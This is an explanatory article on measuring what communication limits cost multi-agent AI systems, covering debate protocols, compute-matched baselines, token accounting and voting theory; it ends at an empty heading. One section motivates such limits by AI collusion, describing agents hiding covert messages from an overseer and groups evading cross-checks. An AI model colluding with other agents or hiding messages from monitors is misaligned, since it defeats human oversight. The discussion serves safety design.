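# Measuring what communication limits cost multi-agent AI systems: baselines at equal compute

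## What a communication limit is and how its cost is defined

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together, usually by sending one another text. A communication limit is a rule on which agents may exchange messages, how often, or how much. It may forbid all messages, let each agent read messages from only one or two others, or cap how much text they exchange. Such a limit can make a system safer or cheaper, but it can also make the system worse at its task. A limit's capability tax is how much worse the limited system performs than an unlimited system with the same resources.

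The condition about resources makes the tax hard to measure. Agents that exchange messages usually also compute more than agents that do not, and extra computation alone tends to improve answers. A plain comparison of the two therefore counts the benefit of the extra computation as a benefit of the messages.

### Agents, tokens and topology

Large language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The instructions, the question, messages from other agents and the model's own answer must all fit within it. An agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions and its own context, sometimes with tools such as a search engine. Two agents can run on the same model and still count as two, because neither has access to the other's context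 unless something passes text between them.

A generation, or call, is one complete answer from an agent. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so several calls with the same question are separate attempts that can produce different answers.

The topology of a system is the pattern of who can read whom. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, represents it as a directed graph in which agents are nodes and an edge from one agent to another means that the first can send information to the second. In a full topology every agent reads every other, so ten agents have 90 edges. A sparse topology in which each of the ten reads two peers has 20. Designers have also tried chains, stars with one agent at the hub, and separate groups that pass only summaries to each other. Motger and colleagues found that 72.2% of the 151 approaches they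 counted use the full topology, which they attribute more to convention than to systematic comparison.

The context window also limits communication. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) formalises this limit as W/m, the most messages an agent can read at a time if it can process W tokens and each message is m tokens long. With a window of 32,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, an agent can read answers from at most sixteen peers, and fewer once the question and instructions are included. Above some number of agents, a full topology with unabridged messages is therefore impossible.

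### The debate protocol

Most research on the value of messages between agents uses multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Each agent first answers the question alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and keeps or revises its own answer. After a fixed number of such rounds, the agents' final answers go to a vote.

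*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines debate formally, with N agents and T rounds. In round 1, agent i draws an answer y(i,1) from the model's distribution of answers to the question. In each later round t, agent i sees all the answers from round t − 1, including its own, and produces y(i,t). The system outputs the most frequent answer among y(1,T), …, y(N,T). When T = 1, no agent sees any other agent's answer, so the procedure is a majority vote over independent answers.

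Suppose three agents work on a sum and answer 42, 42 and 36 in the first round. The third agent reads the others' working, finds a term it had dropped, and changes its answer to 42. Debate is meant to allow this kind of correction. But if 36 was right, the same two messages could persuade the only correct agent to abandon its answer.

In 38.4% of the debate approaches surveyed by Motger and colleagues, a separate judge has a role, often making the final decision. In some versions, agents speak in turn instead of all at once, and they are not always asked to reach agreement. In any of these versions, a communication limit changes what an agent sees before it revises its answer. Under sparse debate, for example, agent i sees the previous answers of only a few neighbours.

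### Why designers limit communication

Much of the interest in communication limits comes from worries about collusion, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In a market, sellers' agents might collude to keep prices high. Collusion also threatens oversight, because several proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and the check fails if the two cooperate. Hammond and colleagues also worry that a group may acquire capabilities or goals that none of its members has. In their example, narrow systems that separately plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals could together design dangerous compounds. They call this part of their discussion speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no risky instance among agents built on language models.

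Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, adapt measures that authorities use against cartels into rules that limit collusion between AI agents. The sealed-bid auction becomes a one-shot protocol in which agents act without seeing what the others are currently doing. Designers can also restrict messages to task-relevant information, filter free-form text, withhold full conversation histories, or rotate agents' identities so that no standing partnerships form. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that restricting communication also hinders legitimate cooperation on shared tasks, which is the loss a capability tax measures.

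Monitoring open channels is an alternative to limiting them, but agents can hide messages in innocent-looking text. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, got covert messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

There is some direct but limited evidence that the channel itself matters. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel, without instructing them to misuse it, and repeated this with nineteen models. With eleven of the models (57.89%), the pair did better relative to its teammates than when everyone shared one public channel. But if the channel had no effect, chance alone would produce an improvement in about half the models, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra capacity to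 communicate.

Limits are not a complete remedy for collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, whose margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations. The suspected mechanism was that the algorithms adapted to prices, which requires no messages. A limit can also cut links that make the system safer. Nakamura and colleagues advise designers to preserve paths through which agents can cross-check one another's claims, and Idowu and colleagues warn that restrictions may stop an agent from reporting collusion it is part of. A safety case for a limit therefore has to specify which links are cut and which are kept.

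The other motive for limiting communication is to save money. Every message uses tokens when it is written and more when it is read, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that designers can remove a substantial part of redundant communication without further training the models. Sparse debate also serves this motive, since *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes it as a variant of full debate meant to improve efficiency. A designer who only wants to save money can drop the limit wherever it hurts performance. One who limits communication for safety probably cannot, and so has more reason to want to know the tax in advance.

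### Nine generations against one

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* reported that debate outperformed single-model baselines, including step-by-step prompting and self-reflection, on six tasks. Such a lead does not necessarily measure the value of letting agents communicate.

A debate with three agents and three rounds uses nine generations. It differs from a single call both in letting the agents exchange messages and in using nine generations instead of one. Extra generations can help even without message exchange. If a model answers a question correctly more often than it gives any particular wrong answer, the most common of nine independent answers will usually be right more often than a single answer. Sampling one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer is called self-consistency.

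So the fair baseline for that debate is a vote over nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) uses this comparison in its experiments, matching three-round debates among three, five and seven agents with votes over 9, 15 and 21 independent samples. More generally, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* calls for a comparison with the best single-agent baseline at the same total cost. Matching the number of calls does not quite guarantee equal compute, because debaters also read their peers' answers.

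When extra sampling helps, a comparison that doesn't match compute makes communication look more valuable than it is, and so overstates the cost of limiting it. A designer relying on that comparison could reject a safety limit that barely reduces performance, when most of the measured difference came from the model getting more attempts.

### The capability tax

Fix the tasks, the score, the models available and a budget B of some stated resource per task. Let P(free, B) be the highest expected score that any design can reach within B when agents may communicate in any way. Let P(L, B) be the highest expected score of any design that stays within B and also obeys the communication limit L. Then

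tax(L, B) = P(free, B) − P(L, B).

Both terms are maxima, so the designer tunes each system separately at budget B, choosing the number of agents and rounds, the prompts, the length of answers, and the aggregator that turns several outputs into one. Deleting every edge from the debate with three agents and three rounds leaves three agents that each reread their own answer twice and then vote, which is a rather poor use of nine calls. A designer who had to work without messages could use the nine calls for nine fresh attempts instead. Likewise, a sparse debate that saves tokens on reading can use them for another agent or another round. Switching off messages in a system built around them therefore overstates the tax if a better design without messages was available at the same budget.

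The tax cannot be negative under this definition. A designer who faces no limit can still choose any design that obeys L, because agents that are free to talk may stay silent. The best design without a limit is therefore at least as good as the best design that obeys L. By the same reasoning, the tax for a ban on all messages is at least as large as the tax for a limit that allows some messages.

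The gap between two particular protocols has no such floor. Standard debate obliges every agent to read its peers whether or not that helps, and a correct agent may give way to two confident wrong ones. Messages also use up tokens and context that could have gone into fresh attempts. When full debate scores below an independent vote at equal budget, the result counts against that way of using messages. It does not mean that a ban on messages has a negative cost, since an unrestricted designer could have run the vote. (The option of silence belongs to the designer here. An agent with an open channel may well use it when it should not.)

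Researchers can't test every possible design, so they use the gap between the protocols they do test as an estimate of the tax. This gap will tend to overstate the tax if they tune the communicating system more carefully than the silent one, and understate it if they do the reverse. Chance also adds error, since a gap of half a percentage point on a test of 100 questions is only half a question.

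Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch between ideal and measurement in *The Collaboration Tax*, which studies a different quantity. They take the score of one agent that holds all the information and subtract the score of two copies that each hold half of it and exchange messages. Their tax measures the loss from dividing the information, whereas the capability tax measures the loss from restricting messages. Building on Jacob Marschak's 1955 economic theory of teams, they prove that their tax is non-negative whenever the best possible central decision-maker does at least as well as the pair. A few of their measured values were still negative, which can happen when the single agent in an experiment performs worse than that ideal decision-maker.

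Accuracy points are only one way to express the tax. It can also take the form of a budget multiplier: the smallest k, no less than 1, for which

P(L, kB) ≥ P(free, B).

A multiplier of 3 means the restricted system needs three times the budget to match the unrestricted one. This form is useful to a designer who has compute to spare and wants to know how much money safety costs.

Sometimes no such k exists, and the multiplier is infinite. As the number of samples grows, a vote converges on the model's most common answer to each question, so adding votes won't help where that answer is wrong. If a message from a peer could have corrected the error, voting without communication may never match the performance of agents that can communicate. This is clearer when each agent has half of the facts a problem requires and only their final answers go to a vote, because an agent can't work out the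 missing facts by thinking longer.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are made up. The budget is measured in calls, both debates have three agents and three rounds, and every system runs on the same model.

| System | Calls | What each agent reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | nothing | 70% |
| Independent votes | 9 | nothing | 78% |
| Sparse debate | 9 | one peer | 79% |
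| Full debate | 9 | both peers | 79.5% |

Full debate scores 79.5%, 9.5 points higher than a single call at 70%. Nine silent votes score 78%, so the sampling gain is 8 points. The remaining 1.5 points are the communication gain.

If each nine-call system is the best of its kind, the cost of a communication limit is the difference between the scores with and without it. Going from full debate to sparse debate lowers the score by 0.5 points. Banning messages altogether lowers it by 1.5 points, 1 of which comes from removing the sparse links. The unmatched comparison would have put the loss from that ban at 9.5 points, more than six times the actual difference.

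If full debate scored 77% and the other scores stayed the same, it would trail the independent votes by 1 point, so the gap between those two protocols would be negative. Neither tax would be negative, because a designer with no restriction would pick sparse debate, at 79%. The tax would be 1 point for a ban on messages and zero for a limit to sparse debate.

With the original figures, the ban would have a multiplier of 3 if independent voting reached 79.5% at 27 calls. If voting levelled off at 79%, the multiplier would be infinite, even though a system with enough calls would fall only half a point short.

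## Which resource to hold equal

The capability tax compares two systems at the same budget B, but B can be measured in calls, tokens, dollars or seconds, and the choice can change the result. A debate among six agents uses the same budget as 18 independent answers by one measure and 60 by another. If a researcher reports only that two systems had "the same compute", readers therefore can't tell how strong the non-communicating baseline was.

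### What a debate costs in tokens

Suppose n agents debate a question of q tokens for r rounds. Each agent generates g tokens per round, including a message of m tokens for its peers. From the second round on, each agent reads the latest messages from d peers.

Each agent makes one call per round, so there are n·r calls, and

generated = n·r·g.

Every call contains the question, so each agent reads r·q tokens of question. In every round but the first it also reads d messages of m tokens. Over all agents,

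read = n[r·q + (r − 1)·d·m].

If six agents answer a 200-token question over three rounds, and each answer is 500 tokens long and read in full by peers, the agents generate 6 × 3 × 500 = 9,000 tokens. In a full topology, where d is 5, they read 6 × (600 + 5,000) = 33,600 tokens. In a ring, where each agent reads only its two neighbours, they read 6 × (600 + 2,000) = 15,600. The ring cuts the number of tokens read by more than half but doesn't change the number generated.

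An independent answer to the same question requires reading 200 tokens and generating 500. Dividing the amount of a resource the debate uses by the amount one such answer uses gives the number of answers a vote should get. The unit in the money row below is the price of reading one token, and generating a token is assumed to cost five times as much.

| Unit | Cost of full debate | Cost of one independent answer | Answers that match full debate | Answers that match the ring |
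|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 18 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Generated tokens | 9,000 | 500 | 18 | 18 |
| Money | 78,600 | 2,700 | 29 | 22 |
| Total tokens | 42,600 | 700 | 60 | 35 |

The last three rows all follow from one formula. If a generated token costs p times as much as a token read, the matched number of independent answers is

N = n·r + n(r − 1)·d·m / (q + p·g).

The first term is the number of calls in the debate. The second converts the reading of peers' messages into an equivalent number of independent answers. Total tokens correspond to p = 1 and the money row to p = 5. As p grows, the second term approaches zero, so the sum approaches the count by generated tokens.

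By the same formula, the choice of unit hardly matters when agents generate long hidden reasoning before a short answer, as many current models do, and send only the answer to their peers. If each agent generated 5,000 tokens per round and sent 500 of them, full debate would match 18 independent answers by generated tokens, 19 by money and 23 by total tokens. A long question also brings the counts closer together, because the model has to read it for every independent answer too. With the original 500-token answers and a 20,000-token question, the count by total tokens falls from 60 to 19.

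Some designs use more tokens than the formula gives. Agents that reread their own last answer read d + 1 messages per round, which brings the full debate to 39,600 tokens read. Keeping all their peers' messages from earlier rounds instead brings it to 48,600. A judge that picks the final answer adds tokens, while a majority vote adds none. In a full topology d is n − 1, so the number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Twelve agents would generate twice as many tokens as six and read about four times as many.

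### Calls and tokens

Calls are the easiest resource to count, because a designer knows how many there will be before running anything. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the count as a rough proxy. In the second round of the full debate above, a call handles 3,200 tokens, while an independent answer handles 700, yet each counts as one call. Matching calls therefore favours systems with long prompts or long answers. It suits a designer whose provider caps the number of requests.

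A budget of generated tokens covers everything the agents write, including hidden reasoning, messages and instructions to tools. What they read doesn't count towards the budget, which favours communication, and full debate uses the same amount as a ring. This unit suits the question of whether messages help agents that write a fixed amount. It also tracks the slow part of the work, since a model generates tokens one at a time but can process prompt tokens in parallel.

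Thinking tokens are a narrower category, which Tran and Kiela (2026) define in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* as the tokens a system uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. Holding them equal suits the question of whether one line of thought or several makes better use of the same amount of thinking. However, text that an agent writes outside its reasoning isn't counted, so the comparison favours teams whose members explain themselves at length in their messages.

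Total tokens are the sum of the tokens that models read and write. Wang and colleagues prefer this unit because it reflects computation and favours no particular provider. It counts a message once when an agent writes it and again for every peer that reads it, so it favours independent sampling on short questions. Some interfaces can draw many answers from a single prompt, and Wang and colleagues then count the input only once in the monetary cost. Counting it once in total tokens as well would allow 84 independent answers, instead of 60, for the same total as the full debate.

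Total tokens work less well on long tasks, where an agent rereads the growing history at every step. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent serving simulated customers read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Yang and Shi concluded that matching total tokens would mostly penalise a team for duplicated prompts. The ratio depends heavily on the model, and was only about 17 to 1 in a later run with a model that reasons at length.

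### Money and cached prompts

Providers usually charge one rate per token read and another per token generated. Wang and colleagues observed in 2024 that the two rates were equal at many providers, so matching systems on money there was the same as matching them on total tokens. Where generated tokens cost more than tokens read, matching on money falls between matching on total tokens and matching on generated tokens.

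Comparing systems at equal monetary cost shows buyers which one gives the best results for a given budget. It also works for agents that run on different models, where a token does not represent the same amount of computation. But the result depends on the provider's prices and becomes outdated when they change.

Prompt caching also complicates the cost calculation. A provider can store its processed version of the start of a prompt, reuse it when a later prompt starts with the same text, and charge less for that part. Yang and Shi recomputed their costs with separate rates for uncached input, cached input and output, and matched the recorded totals to the cent. Pricing all input at the full rate would have overstated the cost of their Gemini agents by 42%.

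Suppose cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate. If all the input in the example came from the cache, for both debaters and independent samples, the match by money would fall from 29 answers to 19. A real debate would fall between these numbers, because a provider has to process each new message at least once. Caching probably also shrinks the saving from a sparse topology. Agents in a full debate read nearly the same messages, so most of the processing can be reused if the messages are listed in the same order. Less can be reused in the ring, where no two agents read the same pair.

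### Time and context windows

Wall-clock time depends on the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore list sequential depth separately from the number of calls when they compare architectures. If six agents can run at once, three rounds of debate take roughly as long as generating 1,500 tokens in sequence, plus the time to read messages. Generating eighteen independent answers in parallel takes as long as generating 500 tokens. A single agent that wrote all 9,000 tokens would take about six times as long as the debate.

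Holding time equal favours many agents that don't communicate over a debate, and a debate over one agent that thinks for a long time. It is the right choice for a service with a deadline, but it needs a second cap on money or tokens, because a designer with enough hardware can run any number of samples in parallel before the deadline. Measured seconds also vary with the load on the provider's servers, so the number of tokens in the longest chain is easier for others to reproduce.

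Researchers can also hold context windows equal, which limits the size of each call instead of the total. In the example, the largest context any agent needs is 3,200 tokens in full debate, 1,700 in the ring and 700 for an independent answer. A single agent that wrote 9,000 tokens in one call would need 9,200.

Holding windows equal can mean giving every agent the same window, which favours the team, since six agents then have six windows and the single agent has one. It can also mean making the team divide one window among its members, which favours the single agent. The first arrangement is closer to practice, because designers can usually start another agent but cannot enlarge a model's window. It also fits the question of whether to divide material that is too long for one agent to use well. Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument for a single agent assumes that the agent makes perfect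 use of its whole context.

### How published comparisons set the budget

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, but their way of measuring compute is still a useful starting point. They capped each question at 20 calls or 10,000 tokens, counting input plus output. The call cap allowed 20 independent answers, or a debate of six agents over three rounds, which takes 18 calls. They then plotted accuracy against both calls and tokens, so readers can compare methods at any budget along the curve. The two caps can allow very different amounts of debate. With messages as long as those in the example above, a debate would pass 10,000 tokens in its second round, before the second agent wrote anything in that round.

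According to Yang and Shi, another 2024 protocol, by Kapoor and colleagues, compares accuracy with cost in dollars. Yang and Shi consider dollars suitable for claims about deployment, but they did not use them for their own main comparison because compute and architecture would then vary together.

#### Requested and actual thinking

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent the whole thinking budget in one call. In their main team design, a planner breaks the question into k steps, and the agent on each step gets 1/k of the budget. Debaters also split the budget evenly. Tran and Kiela tried to keep planners and aggregators close to budget-neutral, whereas Yang and Shi count every component against the budget.

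The budget was a ceiling that systems did not have to reach. With a ceiling of 10,000 thinking tokens on one set of questions, a single agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B used 1,307 on average. Debate used 4,061 and an independent ensemble 5,571, roughly three and four times as many. With a ceiling of 500, all three used between 474 and 500, so the tighter ceiling made their token use nearly equal.

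Google's documentation describes the thinking-budget parameter for its Gemini 2.5 models as a guide, not a hard cap. When Tran and Kiela raised the requested budget for a single agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the average number of thinking tokens reported by the interface rose from 637 to 1,687. Their estimate of the visible reasoning rose by only five tokens, to about 359 (251 words).

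Tran and Kiela call the reported counts inflated, but they also suggest that the counts may include internal reasoning that the interface doesn't display. If so, the reported counts are the better measure of computation, because the visible text understates it.

Their tables show a different mismatch at small budgets. On one benchmark they requested 100 thinking tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each system, but the interface reported 84 for the single agent, 320 for the team that works in steps and 403 for the ensemble. The two multi-agent systems therefore used roughly four to five times as many thinking tokens as the single agent. A likely reason is that the model has a minimum thinking budget per call, so agents assigned less than the minimum got more than they were assigned.

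Tran and Kiela matched requested budgets anyway, arguing that the request is the only quantity a researcher can control directly. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but the computation can still differ, so researchers who use this method should report the provider's counts alongside the requested budgets.

#### Matched iterations

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four team architectures on tasks with tools. They matched the maximum total number of iterations, so each member of a team had fewer than the single agent. They also report that all systems had matched reasoning-token budgets, with a mean of 4,800 tokens per trial.

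Other figures in the paper seem inconsistent with equal compute. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns per trial, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response, and the team with the most communication averaged 44.3. The paper's figures for success per 1,000 tokens suggest that this team used nearly five times as many tokens as the single agent. Both could still have used the same number of reasoning tokens if the difference lay in other tokens, but then only part of their total token use would have been matched. Yang and Shi found no description of a token limit enforced during each trial, and some trials could have used far more tokens than the average.

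#### One ledger for the whole team

Yang and Shi tried to enforce the limit. Each team had one agent that talked to the customer and planned, one that used the database, and one that advised on policy. All three shared one budget of completion tokens, which are the tokens a model generates in response to a prompt. Hidden reasoning, tool instructions and messages between agents counted towards the budget. Input did not, and Yang and Shi reported it separately.

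To calibrate the ledger, Yang and Shi first ran the single agent for 150 episodes with no ceiling for each combination of model and task domain. They took the 75th percentile of its token use and gave the team four times that amount per episode. For GPT-5-mini on airline tasks, the percentile was 27,477 tokens and the ceiling was 109,908. They chose a factor of four because it was the smallest whole multiple that would not have cut off any single-agent episode in the calibration runs.

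Before each call, the software reserved tokens from what was left, and afterwards it deducted what the agent had used. When few tokens remained, the software sent the team a notice to finish with the customer. When too few remained for a typical call, the episode ended, and Yang and Shi scored it as it stood and recorded that the budget had run out. If a call hit its limit halfway through a tool instruction, its tokens still counted against the budget, but the software did not carry out the instruction. Token use stayed within the budget in all but three team episodes, where the provider exceeded it by at most 1.8%.

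A shared ledger favours a team more than fixed shares do, because an agent that needs little leaves more for the others. It still equalises only the limit, so actual use can differ. In the 13 combinations that passed the study's mechanical checks, the teams' median use was 2.8 to 6.1 times the single agent's. The single agent ran without a ceiling or a warning notice, which is a small asymmetry in its favour.

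| Protocol | What it holds equal | How the limit works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Calls, or input plus output tokens | Cap per question, with accuracy plotted at smaller budgets | The two caps can stop a debate at different points |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Dollars | Accuracy plotted against cost | Prices change |
| Tran and Kiela | Requested thinking tokens | Ceiling divided among agents | Actual thinking can differ several-fold |
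| Kim and colleagues | Maximum iterations and mean reasoning tokens | Matched across systems | Total token use appears unequal |
| Yang and Shi | Completion tokens | One enforced ceiling per episode for all agents | Reading is free, and teams use more of the ceiling |

### Choosing a unit

A designer should hold equal the resource that would run out first. For a service with a deadline, that is time, and the comparison should also cap cost. A buyer who pays by the token should match money and state the date, the prices and how cached input is treated. Someone with a fixed stock of hardware can start from total tokens. A researcher who wants to know whether messages themselves improve reasoning should match generated tokens, counting hidden reasoning and the output of every planner or judge, and enforce the token limit during the run.

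For a communication limit, it makes sense to report both generated and total tokens, because such a limit most directly reduces reading. Matching generated tokens gives the tokens a system reads zero weight, which favours communication and tends to give the larger estimate of the tax. Matching total tokens gives them the same weight as the tokens it writes and tends to give the smaller estimate. As long as input is counted the same way for both systems, any weight in between gives a matched number of answers in between.

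Suppose that, in the example, a vote over 60 answers is at least as accurate as a vote over 18. If full debate loses to the vote over 18 or beats the vote over 60, the result is the same however heavily reading is counted. If it beats the vote over 18 but loses to the vote over 60, its advantage depends on that weight, and the researcher should report the weight at which the advantage disappears.

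Comparing systems in a single unit can leave out a lot. Yang and Shi's teams generated 2.8 to 6.1 times as many tokens as the single agent at the median, but the agents' calls cost only 2.3 to 4.0 times as much in dollars.

Reporting several units takes little extra work, because one log can supply them all. For each call, the log should record the fresh input, cached input, hidden reasoning and visible output, along with the start and finish times. It also helps to distinguish text sent by other agents from text returned by tools, as *Token Economics for LLM Agents* does when it classifies tokens. A designer can then see how much of the input a communication limit would remove, and can recalculate the bill when prices change.

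## Baselines without communication

Fixing the compute budget doesn't determine how a system without messages should use it. The capability tax compares the best designs with and without the communication limit, so a researcher has to know which designs without messages exist and what can be learned from each.

### Self-consistency

The most common baseline comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The model samples several answers, reasoning step by step before each one, and only the final answers count in the vote.

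In one example, a 60-mile bike trip includes a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, the model's likeliest reasoning gave 40 miles. Two sampled answers reached the correct 25 by different routes, one subtracting both end stretches from 60 and the other placing the second stop at mile 45. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones.

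With self-consistency over 40 samples, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of a set of school maths problems, up from 56.5%. The samples share a model and a prompt and cannot influence one another, so self-consistency shows the gain from sampling alone. Wang, Wei and colleagues also found that five or ten samples usually provide most of that gain.

### What a vote is worth

The standard argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its conditions: there are two options, and an odd number of voters who are equally competent, more likely right than wrong, and independent of one another. Under those conditions a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For n voters who are each right with probability p, it is

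P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Nine voters at 60% give 73.3%. Twenty-five give about 85%, and 101 about 98%.

Language models don't meet the independence condition, because they tend to fail on the same questions. Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' errors across questions: 0 if one voter's mistakes are no guide to the other's, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of a single vote σ². The share of right votes among n independent voters has variance σ²/n. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the variance is

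σ²[1 + ρ(n − 1)] / n.

Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)).

Nine votes at ρ = 0.3 therefore count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent votes. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. At a correlation of only 0.1, a committee of a thousand counts as about ten independent voters (*Odds Law*, 2026).

A normal approximation converts these numbers into accuracy. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) applies this method to debate. For voters who are each 60% accurate, with ρ = 0.3, the approximation gives an accuracy of about 63% with nine votes and about 65% with an unlimited number. Nine independent votes would gain 13 points over a single voter, so correlation removes most of the gain.

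### Why votes saturate and entrench errors

Samples from one model are correlated because questions differ, even though the model draws each sample without seeing the others. Nearly every sample is right on an easy question, and most are wrong on a misleading one. In the invented test sets below, every question has two possible answers, and a single answer from the model is right 60% of the time on average.

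| Chance of a right answer | ρ | Effective votes out of nine | Accuracy of nine votes | Accuracy of unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 9 | 73% | 100% |
| 70% on three quarters, 30% on the rest | 0.125 | 4.5 | 70% | 75% |
| 90% on half, 30% on the other half | 0.375 | 2.3 | 55% | 50% |

In the middle row, voting gains 10 points with nine samples and can gain at most 5 more with additional samples. Self-consistency saturates because nine votes are enough to identify the model's most likely answer on most questions, so further votes only settle the close ones.

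In the bottom row, voting lowers overall accuracy. It raises accuracy on the easy half from 90% to almost 100%, but cuts it on the misleading half from 30% to 10%, because the wrong answer is more likely there and a majority vote selects it more reliably than a single sample does. The effective number of votes can't be used to detect this problem, because it measures how steady the vote share is, and the share can be steady even when the majority is wrong.

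With more than two options, the right answer needs only to beat the most popular wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues express this with c, the share of errors that fall on that wrong answer. A model that is right with probability β has a positive margin when β > (1 − β)c, which rearranges to

β > c / (1 + c).

If errors spread evenly over three wrong options, c is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%. If they all fall on one wrong option, the threshold is 50%. A model that is right 40% of the time would gain from voting in the first case and lose in the second.

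In practice, errors can be heavily concentrated on one wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Ensembles with the team's mix of models

If a team contains several models, samples from only one of them make a poor control, because any difference in results could come from the mix of models as well as the messages. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared each three-model debate with independent answers drawn in equal shares from the same three models, which isolates the effect of the messages.

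They handled sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's choices are, in the same way. Their debaters had slightly different temperatures, so they ran self-consistency both at a single temperature and with the debaters' range of temperatures. Using the range changed accuracy by less than half a point on average, so it can't account for much in their comparisons.

Models from different developers can still make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, against about 94% in a simulation where models with the same error rates voted independently. Pairs from the same developer were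 only slightly more correlated than other pairs.

The answer key in that study was the majority view of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, so several models might have shared a defensible reading that was marked wrong. This probably doesn't fully explain the low effective number of votes, which was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A vote among correlated models can also score lower than the strongest model alone. The best single model matched Kohli's panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. On Colombian law, a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%. An ensemble with the same mix of models as the team is therefore the right control for the effect of messages, but it may not be the best design without communication. If communication is banned, a designer could give all the calls to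 the strongest model, so an estimate of the performance lost to the ban should include that option.

Varying the input to one model may sometimes produce more useful diversity than using models from different developers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) identified speakers at council meetings with three classifiers built on the same model, each given a different representation of the input. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote scored 87.7%, higher than any of the three alone.

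### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, the designer samples N answers, scores each with a verifier or judge, and returns the highest-scoring one. A verifier might run a program against tests or check a proof. A judge is usually another language model that compares or grades the answers. This baseline shows how much of the benefit of communication could come from independent attempts and a good way to choose among them.

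Selection by a verifier can work better than voting when correct answers are rare. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 10% and N = 9, this probability is 61%, and a perfect verifier would always find a correct answer if there was one. A vote would usually fail at these values, unless the errors were widely scattered. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* about very hard maths problems, where samples differ so much that a majority vote without a verifier may miss a correct solution.

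The model's confidence is a weak substitute for a verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues returned the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability. This improved on a single answer, but by much less than a vote over the same number of samples did.

### One agent with the whole budget

A single agent can also use the entire compute budget on one long chain of reasoning. It never has to start again or summarise its work for another agent, so comparing it with a team tests whether dividing the work among several contexts helps. Tran and Kiela used this baseline in their comparison at equal thinking budgets.

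Getting the agent to use the budget is the difficult part. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave single agents running on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ten times the usual output allowance and told them to work carefully and check the result. Every model stopped early, after using about two to five times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Ministral-3-8B's score rose from 53.7% to 70.0% on hard multiple-choice questions but fell from 24.7% to 18.7% on arithmetic problems. The instructions changed along with the allowance, so either could have caused these changes.

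A researcher can divide a budget of generated tokens into one long chain, many short ones, or something in between. Nguyen and colleagues capped a single agent's output at different lengths and found that accuracy is near zero below the length a solution needs, rises steeply around that length, and then flattens. Splitting the budget into too many chains cuts each off before it reaches an answer, while using it all on one chain may waste the tokens generated after accuracy flattens. Researchers should therefore try several splits before choosing a baseline.

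### Revision without peers

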